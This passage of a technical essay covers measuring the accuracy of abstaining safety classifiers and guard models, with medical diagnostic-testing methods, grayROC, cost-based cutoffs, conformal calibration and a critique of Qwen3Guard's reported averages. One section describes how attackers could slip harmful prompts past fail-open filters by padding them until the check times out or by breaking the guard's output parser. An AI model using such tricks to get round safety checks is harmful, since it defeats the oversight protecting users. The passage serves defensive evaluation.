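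The way inconclusive results are counted can also change which of two tests looks better. In *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT written descriptions of 300 growths in or near the ovaries and asked whether each was more likely benign or malignant. The model gave no clear answer in 27 cases with a basic prompt and in 13 with a prompt that added a blood marker. The researchers counted these replies as errors, which gave an accuracy of 73.3% for the basic prompt and 74.7% for the longer one. Excluding the unclear replies from the same counts gives 80.6% and 78.0%, which puts the basic prompt ahead. Neither gap means much with 300 patients, but a developer choosing between two guard models on a leaderboard could face the same reversal.

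### What the reporting standards ask for

STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, is a checklist for reporting diagnostic studies. Under item 15 of the 2015 version, authors should report "how indeterminate index test or reference standard results were handled." The index test is the one under evaluation, and the reference standard is the source of the correct answer. The EQUATOR Network's guide to the item, *15. Indeterminate results*, notes that indeterminate results have made up as much as 40% of all results for some tests. It encourages authors to always report how often these results occurred and why.

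The guide lists several conventions, including a "worst-case scenario" (the saboteur corner) and a "best-case scenario" (the oracle corner), and the item doesn't prescribe one. An author complies by reporting either scenario, or by dropping the indeterminate results and saying so. Two studies can therefore both follow STARD and publish figures that aren't directly comparable.

STARD-AI, published in 2025, adapts the STARD checklist to tests that use AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), it keeps STARD's core principles and adds recommendations on topics such as data origin, annotation, preprocessing, external evaluation and fairness. None of the additions named in that paper covers models that return no verdict. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) lists STARD-AI's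 greater length as a limitation because a long checklist may discourage authors from using it.

Shinkins and colleagues combined 22 systematic reviews that had checked published studies against the older version of STARD. Only 400 of 1,156 studies (35%) adequately reported whether there were inconclusive results. The share ranged from 0 to 66% between reviews, and they suspect this is partly because the reviewers read the requirement differently. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a similar figure, about a third, for acute care medicine, and report that 40% of studies of coronary CT angiography excluded inconclusive results from the analysis.

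Some studies still exclude inconclusive results, and this can be harmless. *Prospective blinded interim evaluation of a portable radiofrequency device TES HT* (2026), which tested a device for patients with head injuries on 321 participants, excluded three examinations from its accuracy figures because movement had spoiled them. It reports the number and the reason, so a reader can count the three as errors and see how little the figures change. Readers could correct a safety evaluation just as easily if it excluded failed outputs but reported how many were in each class.

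### Why intention to diagnose should not stand alone

Schuetz and colleagues recommend intention to diagnose because it gives a more realistic picture of a test's clinical potential. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, also recommend it, because dropping ambiguous patients leaves an unrepresentative sample of clear-cut ones. The method guards well against inflated figures because it gives the lower bound on both sensitivity and specificity, but it misleads readers who take that bound for an estimate.

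Counting every inconclusive result as an error penalises a test even for results that a quick repeat would settle. Saluzzo, Mantegani and colleagues (2021), in *SARS-CoV-2 Antibody Rapid Tests*, evaluated 11 cheap COVID antibody tests and repeated each indeterminate test once before counting, which avoids this penalty. Even after the repeat, the worst of the tests still had 30 indeterminate IgM results out of 395. Counting the remaining indeterminate results as positive raised sensitivity by 2% to 8%, depending on the test, and counting them as negative lowered it by 2% to 7%.

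How much that matters depends on how burdensome the test is to repeat. *Diagnostic accuracy of percutaneous transthoracic needle biopsy among peripheral pulmonary lesions* (2024) also uses intention to diagnose, for biopsies that collected too little tissue. A second lung biopsy carries risk, so the penalty seems fair there. A safety classifier that times out is much more like the antibody strip. Suppose it is right on 95% of the harmful items it answers, and would be equally accurate on the 10% of harmful items where the first call fails. Intention to diagnose puts its sensitivity at 85.5%. If the system retries the failed calls and they succeed, the sensitivity is 95%.

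The convention can also lower a test's measured accuracy because of equipment that hospitals are replacing. In *The effectiveness of coronary computed tomography angiography and functional testing* (2024), a later meta-analysis of heart scans, almost half of the patients were scanned on older machines with fewer than 64 detector rows, and these machines produced most of the non-diagnostic results. The meta-analysis's conservative counting lowered the scan's sensitivity and specificity, although newer machines would probably leave fewer scans undecided. Similarly, a parsing bug can lower a classifier's reported figures under this convention, even though a developer may fix it within a day.

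In the typhoid data, a sensitivity of 56% with a specificity of 31% is worse than guessing. No one who uses Typhidot would get those figures by treating all lone IgG results alike, because the test does somewhat better than chance whether they are all counted as positive or all counted as negative.

Ma and colleagues evaluated intention to diagnose by simulating 5,000 meta-analyses of 30 studies each, for a test with a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 90%. When 10% of results were missing, the method underestimated both rates by about 12% of their true value, and its confidence intervals for specificity almost never contained the true value. Excluding the missing results gave nearly unbiased estimates.

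This is weaker evidence for exclusion than it looks, because in every simulated scenario, whether a result was missing depended at most on the patient's disease status. Exclusion has to work under that assumption, but real heart scans may not meet it. Pavlou and colleagues note that unreadable segments occur especially where arteries are calcified, and those may also be the arteries that radiologists would most often get wrong if forced to give an answer. The simulation shows that intention to diagnose can be far too low, but not whether 98.0% or 91.7% is nearer the truth for any actual scanner, which is a reason to print both bounds.

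### Patients do not attack the test

Medical researchers can assume that patients don't try to produce blurred scans, so the rate of blurred scans in a study is a reasonable guide to the rate in a similar hospital. Safety evaluators can't assume the same about users, because if a filter lets undecided inputs through, someone trying to get a harmful prompt past it has good reason to look for inputs that leave it undecided. They might pad the prompt until the check times out, or word it so that the guard model's reply breaks the parser.

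A low failure rate on an ordinary test set then provides little reassurance. The CT urography researchers could justify excluding five technical failures because they had found no link between the failures and cancer. An evaluator might likewise find that timeouts are no more common on harmful test items than on benign ones, but that would change once attackers learned what happens after a timeout and began causing timeouts on harmful inputs.

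Even the lower bound may not hold against attackers who deliberately cause abstentions, because it describes only the items in the test set. The invented classifier flags 150 of the 200 harmful items in that set, so its sensitivity is at least 75%. If attackers could reword 15 of those 150 so that the classifier abstains and the system passes them by default, sensitivity would fall to 67.5%. To find out whether attackers can do this, an evaluator has to include inputs designed to cause abstentions.

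An abstention also has different consequences in the two settings, because a hospital can call back a patient whose scan was unreadable, but a chat system that lets an unchecked prompt through may answer it within seconds. Shinkins and colleagues' advice to report invalid results outside the main table therefore suits safety classifiers poorly. In a system that passes items when the check fails, a failed check on a harmful prompt has the same effect as a miss, so it belongs in the harmful row with the other abstentions.

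## Extending the ROC curve to an indeterminacy zone

A band describes a classifier with fixed cutoffs. A developer who is still choosing the cutoffs has many possible bands to compare, because each pair of cutoffs on a score creates a different gray zone. A test set with 1,000 distinct scores allows almost half a million pairs. *The Fuzzy ROC* (Parmigiani, 2019) describes a way to condense these bands into one plot, and Parmigiani's 2020 paper presents the same method under the name grayROC.

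The paper's opening example is PAM50, a risk score for breast cancer. Doctors follow set strategies for women with low or high scores and decide case by case for those in between. An ordinary ROC curve can't represent that practice because each point on the curve corresponds to a single cutoff.

### How grayROC builds its limits

The method needs a labelled test set, a score for each item, and a cap on the share of items that may go undecided. The user chooses the cap, written γ (gamma). The procedure is:

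1. Sort the distinct scores and find the midpoint between each neighbouring pair.
2. Around each midpoint, place the lower cutoff on the nearest score below and the upper cutoff on the nearest score above. This zone is empty. Then move both cutoffs outward one score at a time, and stop before the undecided share reaches γ. If one cutoff hits the end of the scale, move only the other.
3. For each zone tried, drop the items inside it and compute the AUC of the rest. Keep the zone with the highest AUC, or the smallest such zone if several tie.
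4. Plot two points for that zone, one for oracle resolution and one for saboteur resolution.

For step 4, Parmigiani moves the undecided scores to the edges of the zone. With a lower cutoff $c_L$ and an upper cutoff $c_U$, the oracle scores $x^*$ and the saboteur scores $x^\dagger$ of the undecided items are

$$x^* = \begin{cases} c_L & \text{if benign} \\ c_U & \text{if harmful} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad x^\dagger = \begin{cases} c_U & \text{if benign} \\ c_L & \text{if harmful.} \end{cases}$$

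All other scores stay the same. A single cutoff halfway between $c_L$ and $c_U$ then classifies every item, so both results cover the whole test set. Only the AUC in step 3 excludes the undecided items. The oracle points from all the midpoints form the upper limit of the plot, and the saboteur points form the lower limit.

An item that scores exactly $c_L$ or $c_U$ is undecided according to the paper's prose but decided according to its formulas. This inconsistency affects the results because the cutoffs are always observed scores. The calculations below follow the formulas.

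### Ten scores worked by hand

Suppose that five benign items score .05, .10, .20, .35 and .55, and five harmful items score .30, .45, .60, .80 and .95. The midpoint between .35 and .45 is .40. Widening the zone around it gives these results, with sensitivity before specificity in the last two columns:

| Gray zone | Undecided scores | AUC on decided items | Oracle | Saboteur |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
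| (.35, .45) | none | 0.88 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| (.30, .55) | .35, .45 | 0.94 | 80% / 80% | 60% / 60% |
| (.20, .60) | .30, .35, .45, .55 | 1.00 | 100% / 100% | 60% / 60% |

With γ = 0.3, the method can leave at most two of the ten items undecided, because the undecided share must stay below γ. It picks the zone (.30, .55), which has a higher AUC than the empty zone. But the oracle reaches only 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, the same as a plain cutoff at .40 with no abstentions, so the developer would be paying for reviews that could not improve on that cutoff even with a perfect reviewer. The saboteur falls to 60% on both measures.

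The AUC rises because it measures how well the scores rank harmful items above benign ones. Of the 25 pairs of one harmful and one benign item, three are in the wrong order: .30 with .35, .30 with .55, and .45 with .55. Dropping .35 and .45 removes two of those three pairs, along with seven correctly ordered ones, and leaves one wrong pair in 16. But a cutoff at .40 already classified both dropped items correctly, so the gray zone only replaces two correct verdicts with abstentions. This lowers the lower bounds and cannot raise the upper ones.

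With γ = 0.5 the zone grows to (.20, .60) and also includes the two items that the plain cutoff misclassifies, scored .30 and .55. The upper bounds rise to 100%. The lower bounds stay at 60% because the worst case counts an abstention as an error, so replacing a wrong verdict with an abstention doesn't change them.

Around a different midpoint, .325, the method gives the zone (.20, .45) for γ = 0.3. This zone also leaves two items undecided and has the same AUC, 0.94, but its sensitivity runs from 80% to 100% and its specificity from 60% to 80%, so it is clearly better than the other zone. The plot shows both pairs of points, but the AUC does not distinguish them. A developer can detect zones like (.30, .55) by comparing the oracle's result with that of the best single cutoff inside the zone. If the two are equal, the zone is no improvement on that cutoff.

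The method gives sensible results in the tails. The scores nearest the midpoint .70 all belong to harmful items, and leaving .60 and .80 undecided would lower the AUC to 0.80. The method therefore keeps the zone empty, and both limits coincide with the ordinary ROC curve at 40% sensitivity and 100% specificity.

### Reading a band off an ordinary ROC curve

Flag-all and pass-all lie on the classifier's ordinary ROC curve, at the lower and upper cutoffs of the gray zone. For the zone (.20, .60), flag-all flags all five harmful items and two of the five benign ones, so its sensitivity is 100% and its false positive rate is 40%. Pass-all has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0%.

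The other two corners combine these numbers. The oracle has the sensitivity of the lower cutoff and the specificity of the upper one, and the saboteur has the reverse:

$$\text{oracle: } \big(\text{sens}(c_L),\ \text{spec}(c_U)\big) \qquad \text{saboteur: } \big(\text{sens}(c_U),\ \text{spec}(c_L)\big).$$

You can therefore work out the ranges of sensitivity and specificity for a gray zone from an ordinary table of cutoffs, without special software. If doctors using MedCalc's example test left results between the cutoffs of 108.9 and 114.8 undecided, sensitivity would lie between 76.4% and 90.9%, and specificity between 91.1% and 97.8%.

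grayROC adds a way to choose which of the many rectangles to draw. It marks only the oracle and saboteur corners of each rectangle and draws the ordinary curve as a thin line for comparison.

### A gene that predicts the result of surgery

Parmigiani illustrates the method with ZNF544, a gene whose activity in an ovarian tumour helps predict whether surgeons can remove enough of the tumour. Suppose a hospital wants a specificity of about 80% and a sensitivity of about 70%, which no single cutoff on ZNF544 achieves. With γ = 0.20, an oracle who settled a well-chosen 20% of cases would bring the test close to the target. If the saboteur settled the same cases, the result would fall almost to the diagonal of the plot, where a test is no better than guessing.

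Leaving a fifth of the cases open is thus enough to make the difference between a nearly adequate test and a useless one. A gray zone of the full 20% is necessary only in a narrow range of gene activity, where the two groups of patients overlap most. At very low activity the groups overlap little, so a gray zone helps little or not at all. Another gene, ZNF487, separates the groups better, and at the same γ even its lower limit stays clearly above the diagonal.

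### Two formulas to correct

Anyone who programs grayROC from the published formulas will run into two errors. The formulas for the limits subtract a "cumulative frequency" from one, but the printed frequencies are counts. For the oracle in the zone (.30, .55), one harmful item and four benign items fall below the halfway cutoff, so the formulas give 1 − 1 = 0 and 1 − 4 = −3. Dividing each count by the number of items in its class gives the correct sensitivity, 1 − 1/5 = 80%, and the correct false positive rate, 1 − 4/5 = 20%. The published plots run from 0 to 1, so the mistake is probably only in the text.

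The other error could go unnoticed. Test sets often contain a larger share of harmful items than real traffic, so Parmigiani offers a version of the cap for a target population in which a share π of items is harmful. With $g_0$ benign and $g_1$ harmful items in the gray zone and $n$ items in total, the printed condition is $((1-\pi)g_0 + \pi g_1)/n < \gamma$. The abstention rate in the target population depends on the rate within each class, so with $n_0$ benign and $n_1$ harmful test items the condition should be

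$$(1-\pi)\,\frac{g_0}{n_0} + \pi\,\frac{g_1}{n_1} < \gamma.$$

For the ten scores, the zone (.20, .60) and π = 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.2, although the zone leaves 40% of items undecided. A developer with enough reviewers for 30% of traffic would therefore accept this zone, which would require a third more review capacity than they have. The corrected formula can also be used to estimate how often a classifier will abstain when the share of harmful items changes. The invented classifier, which abstained on 15% of harmful and 5% of benign items, left 6.7% of its test set undecided. In traffic where 1% of items are harmful, it would abstain on 5.1%.

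Another misprint in the 2019 preprint puts the oracle's scores in the saboteur formulas, which would make the two limits identical. The 2020 paper corrects this.

### What the plot leaves out

The result depends heavily on γ, which grayROC leaves to the user by design. Parmigiani suggests comparing plots at several values to weigh the added accuracy against the cost of a human reader. For a safety team, the number of available reviewers often determines the choice. A gray zone is hard to justify if nobody reviews the undecided items.

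A more serious problem is that the same labelled items determine both the zone's cutoffs and the band. The zone (.20, .60) looks perfect under oracle resolution because its cutoffs were chosen using those same ten scores. A new harmful item scoring .15 would fall below the zone, so no reviewer would see it. Choosing the cutoffs on one set of items and calculating the band on another fixes this problem.

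Parmigiani acknowledges that both limits are point estimates with no allowance for sampling error, and suggests resampling the data to see how much they vary. The method also assumes that every item has a known, correct label. The shaded area between the limits, which Parmigiani calls "purely a visual aid", is also easy to misread, because each midpoint has its own gray zone and a deployed classifier has only one.

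A safety classifier can also time out or return an unreadable answer, which leaves the item with no score and therefore no place on the axis. If 2% of harmful items time out, the evaluator has to add them to the harmful abstentions separately.

### Setting the cutoffs from costs

Statisticians have several other ways to choose the two cutoffs, most of which start by assigning losses to errors. The oldest is Chow's rule. Suppose a miss and a false alarm each have a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of $c$. If an item is harmful with probability $p$, the expected loss is $p$ for passing it, $1-p$ for flagging it, and $c$ for abstaining. To minimize the expected loss, the classifier should pass the item when $p < c$, flag it when $p > 1 - c$, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the classifier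 abstains when $p$ is between 20% and 80%. If $c$ is greater than 0.5, abstaining is never worthwhile.

In safety work, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If we assign a loss of 10 to a miss, 1 to a false alarm and 0.2 to a review, the same comparison leads us to pass items below a 2% probability of harm and flag those above 80%. The gray zone now extends much further down than up.

Chow's rule requires exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". How close a guard model comes depends on its design. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) measured an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for a guard model that gives only a label, and a simple rescaling reduced the gap to 1.5. A guard model that reasons before answering put 99.8% of its scores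 at zero or one, so almost none could fall in a gray zone between two cutoffs. When the evaluators allowed a false positive rate of only 1%, the reasoning model kept about a tenth of its sensitivity.

Pietraszek avoids the need for exact probabilities by working with the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. His cost-based model finds the two cutoffs from the curve's slope, the ratio of how common a score is among harmful items to how common it is among benign ones. With $N$ benign and $P$ harmful items and the costs above, the slopes are

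$$\text{upper cutoff: } \frac{1 - 0.2}{0.2}\cdot\frac{N}{P} = 4\,\frac{N}{P}, \qquad \text{lower cutoff: } \frac{0.2}{10 - 0.2}\cdot\frac{N}{P} \approx 0.02\,\frac{N}{P}.$$

With equal numbers of harmful and benign items, a slope of 4 corresponds to an 80% probability that an item is harmful (odds of four to one), and a slope of 0.02 corresponds to about 2%. These probabilities are the cutoffs from Chow's rule. In this model, with the same error losses, a single cutoff without abstention has the lowest expected loss once the loss assigned to a review exceeds about 0.91.

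### Setting the cutoffs from a workload or a target

Costs are often hard to state, so Pietraszek offers two alternatives. The bounded-abstention model caps the share of undecided items and minimizes the error cost of the rest. Staffing can determine the cap. If 10,000 items arrive each hour and reviewers can handle 300 of them, the cap is 3%. The bounded-improvement model sets a maximum error cost and minimizes abstentions. *On the Use of ROC Analysis for the Optimization of Abstaining Classifiers* (Pietraszek, 2007) adds an efficient algorithm for both models.

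In Pietraszek's 2005 experiments on 15 public datasets, the cost-based model had a significantly lower error cost than the best single cutoff in 152 of 180 runs, and the bounded-abstention model did in 179 of 180. The 152 is more meaningful because the cost-based model penalizes each abstention, while the bounded-abstention model divides the error cost by the number of decided items and so can look better just by skipping hard ones. Pietraszek chose the cutoffs on training data and measured the results on separate test data, which grayROC does not do.

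The bounded-abstention model also works better than the AUC rule on the ten scores. With equal error costs, a plain cutoff at .40 gives two errors in ten decisions, or 20%. The zone (.30, .55) gives two errors in eight decisions, or 25%, so the model excludes it as worse than the cutoff. The zone (.20, .45) gives one error in eight, or 12.5%.

Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, prove that when the abstention rate has a fixed cap and both kinds of error count equally, the best rule is to abstain on the items whose probability of being harmful is nearest to one half, until the cap is reached. Chow had derived this in 1957 under narrower assumptions.

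A single cap on the overall abstention rate still doesn't control the band, because the band's widths are the abstention rates within each class. When benign items far outnumber harmful ones, a 5% overall cap could let the classifier abstain on every harmful item. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* proposes separate caps for the two classes, which are the most direct way to control the band for a safety classifier.

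Patrone, Bedekar and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Decision Theory for Diagnostic Testing*, start from a target accuracy for the decided cases and look for the smallest indeterminate class that achieves it. The solution is to remove the cases most likely to be wrong, in order, until the remainder reaches the target. They compare this to filling a bathtub up to a waterline. On a saliva test for COVID antibodies, the method cut the undecided share of 279 validation samples from 25.8% to 14.0%. Their counts also give the band before and after:

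| Cutoffs | Decided-only sensitivity | Sensitivity band | Decided-only specificity | Specificity band |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 100% | 93.1–100% | 99.2% | 65.1–99.5% |
| Smallest indeterminate class | 98.8% | 93.1–98.9% | 99.4% | 81.8–99.5% |

The decided-only figures barely changed, but the band's lower bound on specificity rose by almost 17 points, in exchange for one missed case. The method needs a statistical model of how scores are distributed in each class, and Patrone and colleagues acknowledge that such models are subjective. The method also weights the two kinds of error by prevalence, so when harmful items are rare it can reach its accuracy target with poor sensitivity. They suggest also requiring a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity.

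Medical researchers also set cutoffs by how reliable a positive or negative result has to be. *Measurement of Uncertainty in Prediction of No-Reflow Phenomenon*, a study of 510 heart patients, required 60% of positive results and 95% of negative results to be correct, and put results between the two cutoffs in a gray zone. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, apply the idea to two approved AI systems for reading mammograms. When the researchers allowed no missed cancers among the cases that the AI ruled out, the system with the lower AUC (0.882) could rule out 290 of 1,000 cases, while the system with the higher AUC (0.928) could rule out only 167.

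Guard models could show the same reversal, so AUC is a poor basis for choosing one that will work with reviewers. The figures are fragile, however, because when no misses are allowed, the lowest-scoring cancer in the sample sets the cutoff, and a single unusual or mislabelled case can move it a long way. Kim and colleagues warn that thresholds set this strictly may be unstable.

### Calibrating on benign items

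None of these methods promises that the error rates will hold on new data. Conformal calibration does make such a promise, for one class. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to three email classifiers: a fine-tuned BERT, which is a small language model, and two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. They first score 2,000 emails known to be legitimate. A new email with score $s$ then gets the p-value

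$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of the 2,000 emails that score } s \text{ or higher}}{2{,}001}.$$

If only nine legitimate emails score as high as the new one, $p$ is 10/2,001, just under 0.005. The system clears emails with $p$ above 0.10 and blocks those at or below 0.005. It abstains on those in between, which analysts or specialists review. As long as new legitimate emails resemble the 2,000, the system will on average block or send for review at most 10% of them, and block at most 0.5%.

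This covers both ends of the specificity band. The lower bound should be at least 90% and the upper bound at least 99.5%. It says nothing about sensitivity, which Bista and colleagues measured on a test set of 7,991 emails, about half of them phishing or spam. They report results for one threshold at a time, and combining the results for 0.005 and 0.10 gives these bands:

| Classifier | Distinct scores | Sensitivity band | Specificity band |
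|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 99.2–100% | 90.3–99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 72.9–97.0% | 94.0–99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 56.4–95.3% | 93.3–99.9% |

All three models meet the guarantee on benign emails, but the two general-purpose models leave far more of the harmful emails to reviewers, partly because they gave round numbers such as 0.9 or 0.95. A cutoff can only fall between two such values, so large groups of emails move in or out of the gray zone together. GPT-4o's results are identical for thresholds of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01.

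The coarse scores also make ordinary threshold-setting unreliable. Bista and colleagues tuned a threshold for Claude on validation data, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, but the rate on the test set was 4.0%. Conformal calibration lowered it to 0.8% but reduced sensitivity from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, sensitivity fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, which they consider too low to deploy. Sampling GPT-4o's answer three times and averaging the scores produced 105 distinct values and a sensitivity of 73.2%.

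The guarantee on the false positive rate fails if the benign emails change. When BERT was calibrated on legitimate emails from Enron and tested on another collection, its false positive rate was 2.1%, against a target of 1%. Rewriting harmful emails does not affect the guarantee, but only because it does not cover harmful emails.

### How many labelled items a certificate needs

A developer may instead want statistical proof that a classifier's decisions are accurate enough. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much data that takes. It calls a gate certified if, after a test on fresh labelled items, the upper confidence limit on the gate's error rate is no higher than a set maximum. With a maximum of 10% and 95% confidence, even a gate that makes no mistakes needs 29 decided items to be certified.

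A gate with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 decided items for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 categories of content at once takes 450 items in each category. If the true error rate is 9%, close to the limit, the requirement rises to 13,407 items per category. Most safety test sets are far too small for that, so a developer will often have to widen the gray zone until the error rate on the remaining decisions is well below the limit.

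The share of traffic that remains varies greatly. For a target accuracy of 90%, Priye and colleagues could certify a comment-moderation classifier on 97% of its traffic when they treated the traffic as a whole, or 85% when they certified each of five categories separately. They could certify a gate on an AI agent's tool calls on only 17% of calls, or 9% when the calls were split into four categories. Lowering the target to 80% raised the tool-call figures to 79% and 41%.

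The paper also shows that optimizing on noisy data, as grayROC does when it picks its zones, can be misleading. In simulations of how best to group categories, a planner given the true error rates certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple baseline, but one using estimated rates certified only 0.5 points more. In a separate set of simulations, building candidate groupings on one part of the data and choosing between them on another gained 6.0 points.

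*CorrectGuard* (2026) trains a second model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is correct, and keeps only the verdicts most likely to be right. For Qwen3Guard, it could keep about 36% of verdicts at an error rate of 10%, leaving 64% for review. That error rate, like the certificates, covers only the decided cases.

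## Guard models with a third label: the case of Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, abstains with a third label, "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses this label for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Operators and evaluators can count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode, which is flag-all) or as safe (loose mode, which is pass-all). The model's output is the same in both modes, so their results are two corners of the same band.

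### Where the label comes from

The Qwen team had few examples that anyone had labelled controversial, so it created more from disagreements between models. It had noticed that the mix of training data changes how tolerant a guard model is. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples, the model began to pass borderline items that it had previously flagged. The procedure exploits this effect:

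1. Split the training set, more than 1.19 million examples, into two halves.
2. Train two models on the first half with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one tends to flag doubtful items and the other tends to pass them.
3. Let both models label the second half, and mark every item on which they conflict as controversial.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help correct the remaining labelling errors, and trained Qwen3Guard on the result. At one point the report swaps the two training mixes, giving the extra safe examples to the model that tends to flag, which contradicts the team's finding. This is probably a slip in the text, and the method only needs the two models to differ.

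Unlike Pietraszek's abstaining classifier, Qwen3Guard uses the disagreement only to label training data, and a single model learns to predict those labels. A "controversial" label therefore means roughly that a different training mix could have changed the verdict. Safety policies may often differ on such items, but the procedure never checks an item against two policies.

### The headline average

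On seven English benchmarks for classifying prompts, the report gives the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, an average F1 of 90.0. The best rival, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0. A note under the results explains that Qwen3Guard's average uses the better mode on each benchmark. The separate scores are:

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode | PolyGuard-Qwen-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | 71.5 |
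| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | 74.1 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | 90.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 |
| **Average** | **86.2** | **86.3** | **87.0** |

In either mode alone, Qwen3Guard falls slightly behind PolyGuard. The same is true of the two smaller versions, whose single-mode averages lie between 84.6 and 86.2. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) lists the modes separately and uses six of these benchmarks, on which the 8B model averages 83.9 and 84.3 in the two modes and PolyGuard averages 85.1. Wang and Li have a competing product, which they report averages 87.1, but their Qwen3Guard figures match the Qwen team's.

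The Qwen team also trained a version of the 4B model without the third label. It averages 85.8 on the seven prompt benchmarks. The comparable version with the label averages 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 if the better mode is counted for each benchmark. The whole improvement on prompts therefore comes from having two modes to choose from. On responses, the label seems to help a little, since strict mode averages 83.1, compared with 82.2 for the version without the label.

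Qwen3Guard's lead is more secure on English responses. The 8B model's published average is 83.9, and it scores 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode, while the best rival, WildGuard-7B, scores 79.9. Results in other languages are mixed. On RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 40 languages, strict mode averages 85.0, PolyGuard 80.9 and loose mode only 48.8. On Chinese prompts, both modes are more than ten points ahead of PolyGuard, largely because of an in-house test set about politically sensitive topics. Without that set, loose mode still leads with 81.8, but strict mode, at 78.0, falls just below PolyGuard's 78.5.

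### Different benchmarks, different policies

The Qwen team switches modes because the benchmarks follow different safety policies. Aegis is strict about doubtful prompts, so counting "controversial" as unsafe matches its labels better, while OpenAI Moderation is more permissive. Some benchmark designers want to block a risky prompt before it reaches the model, and others let it through because they expect the model to respond safely.

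NVIDIA's work on the Aegis data supports this explanation. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, had given their annotators a "Needs Caution" category, so that they would not have to call ambiguous items unsafe and thereby block the user. A system could then treat the category either defensively or permissively. They trained a guard model for each reading, with these F1 scores:

| Test set | "Needs Caution" trained as unsafe | "Needs Caution" trained as safe |
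|---|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Aegis | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The permissive model does better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and the defensive one on Aegis, the same pattern that Qwen3Guard showed a year later. A careful reader of the 2024 paper could therefore have predicted the better mode for these three benchmarks. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are predictable without earlier results, because they contain only harmful prompts and flagging more of those can't lower the score. The better mode on each prompt benchmark is also the same for all three sizes of Qwen3Guard. This suggests that the team wasn't just picking lucky scores when it chose modes for the prompt benchmarks.

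The comparison with PolyGuard is still unfair, because PolyGuard had to use one setting throughout. The Qwen team notes that WildGuard-7B suits Aegis but is too restrictive for OpenAI Moderation, so a second, more permissive setting might well have raised WildGuard's average too.

On responses, some of the choices of mode do look like chance. For the XSTest benchmark, the team used loose mode with the 8B model and strict mode with the 4B model, where the difference was 0.3 points. On a multilingual set of responses, the 8B average uses strict mode for Japanese and Korean but loose mode for Chinese and French. A safety policy is unlikely to call for this split. The choices matter little, though, because the two modes score nearly the same.

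A company can legitimately choose the mode that suits its own policy. Under a policy like ToxicChat's, loose mode beats PolyGuard by more than 11 points. But the company has to choose before it sees results on the data used to report performance, for example by choosing the mode on one labelled sample of its own traffic and testing it on another. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model with only two verdicts, likewise sets the model's thresholds on held-out data. The smaller version of that model averages 90.9 on the same seven prompt benchmarks, less than a point above Qwen3Guard's headline average but more than four points above either of Qwen3Guard's modes.

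### Recovering a band from published scores

When every test item is harmful, the two F1 scores are enough to recover the sensitivity band. There are no benign items to flag by mistake, so precision is 100%. With sensitivity $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{F_1}{2-F_1}.$$

SimpleSafetyTests consists of 100 prompts in five areas of severe harm. All 100 appear to be harmful, because every guard model's F1 in the Qwen team's results matches a whole number of caught prompts out of 100 with no false alarms. For the 8B Qwen3Guard model, an F1 of 99.5 in strict mode means 99 caught prompts, and 97.4 in loose mode means 95. The model therefore labeled 95 prompts unsafe, four controversial and one safe, which gives a sensitivity band of 95–99%. The same calculation gives about 97–100% for HarmBench. Neither set can be used to measure specificity.

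On a mixed set, F1 alone doesn't determine sensitivity, since different combinations of hits and false alarms can give the same score. In the running example, pass-all catches 150 of the 200 harmful items with 30 false alarms, for an F1 of 78.9%. A classifier that caught 180 with 76 false alarms would have the same F1, but its sensitivity would be 90% instead of 75%. F1 does set a minimum for sensitivity, because precision can't exceed 100%. For example, Qwen3Guard-8B's loose-mode F1 of 82.8 on ToxicChat means its sensitivity is at least 70.6%. Reporting F1 for each mode also doesn't give the range of possible F1 scores, because the maximum is at the oracle corner and the minimum is at the saboteur corner.

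Precision and recall in both modes, together with the number of items in each class, do give the whole band. If $P$ is the precision, $H$ the number of harmful items and $B$ the number of benign ones, the classifier catches $RH$ harmful items and flags $RH/P$ items in total. The difference is the number of false alarms, so

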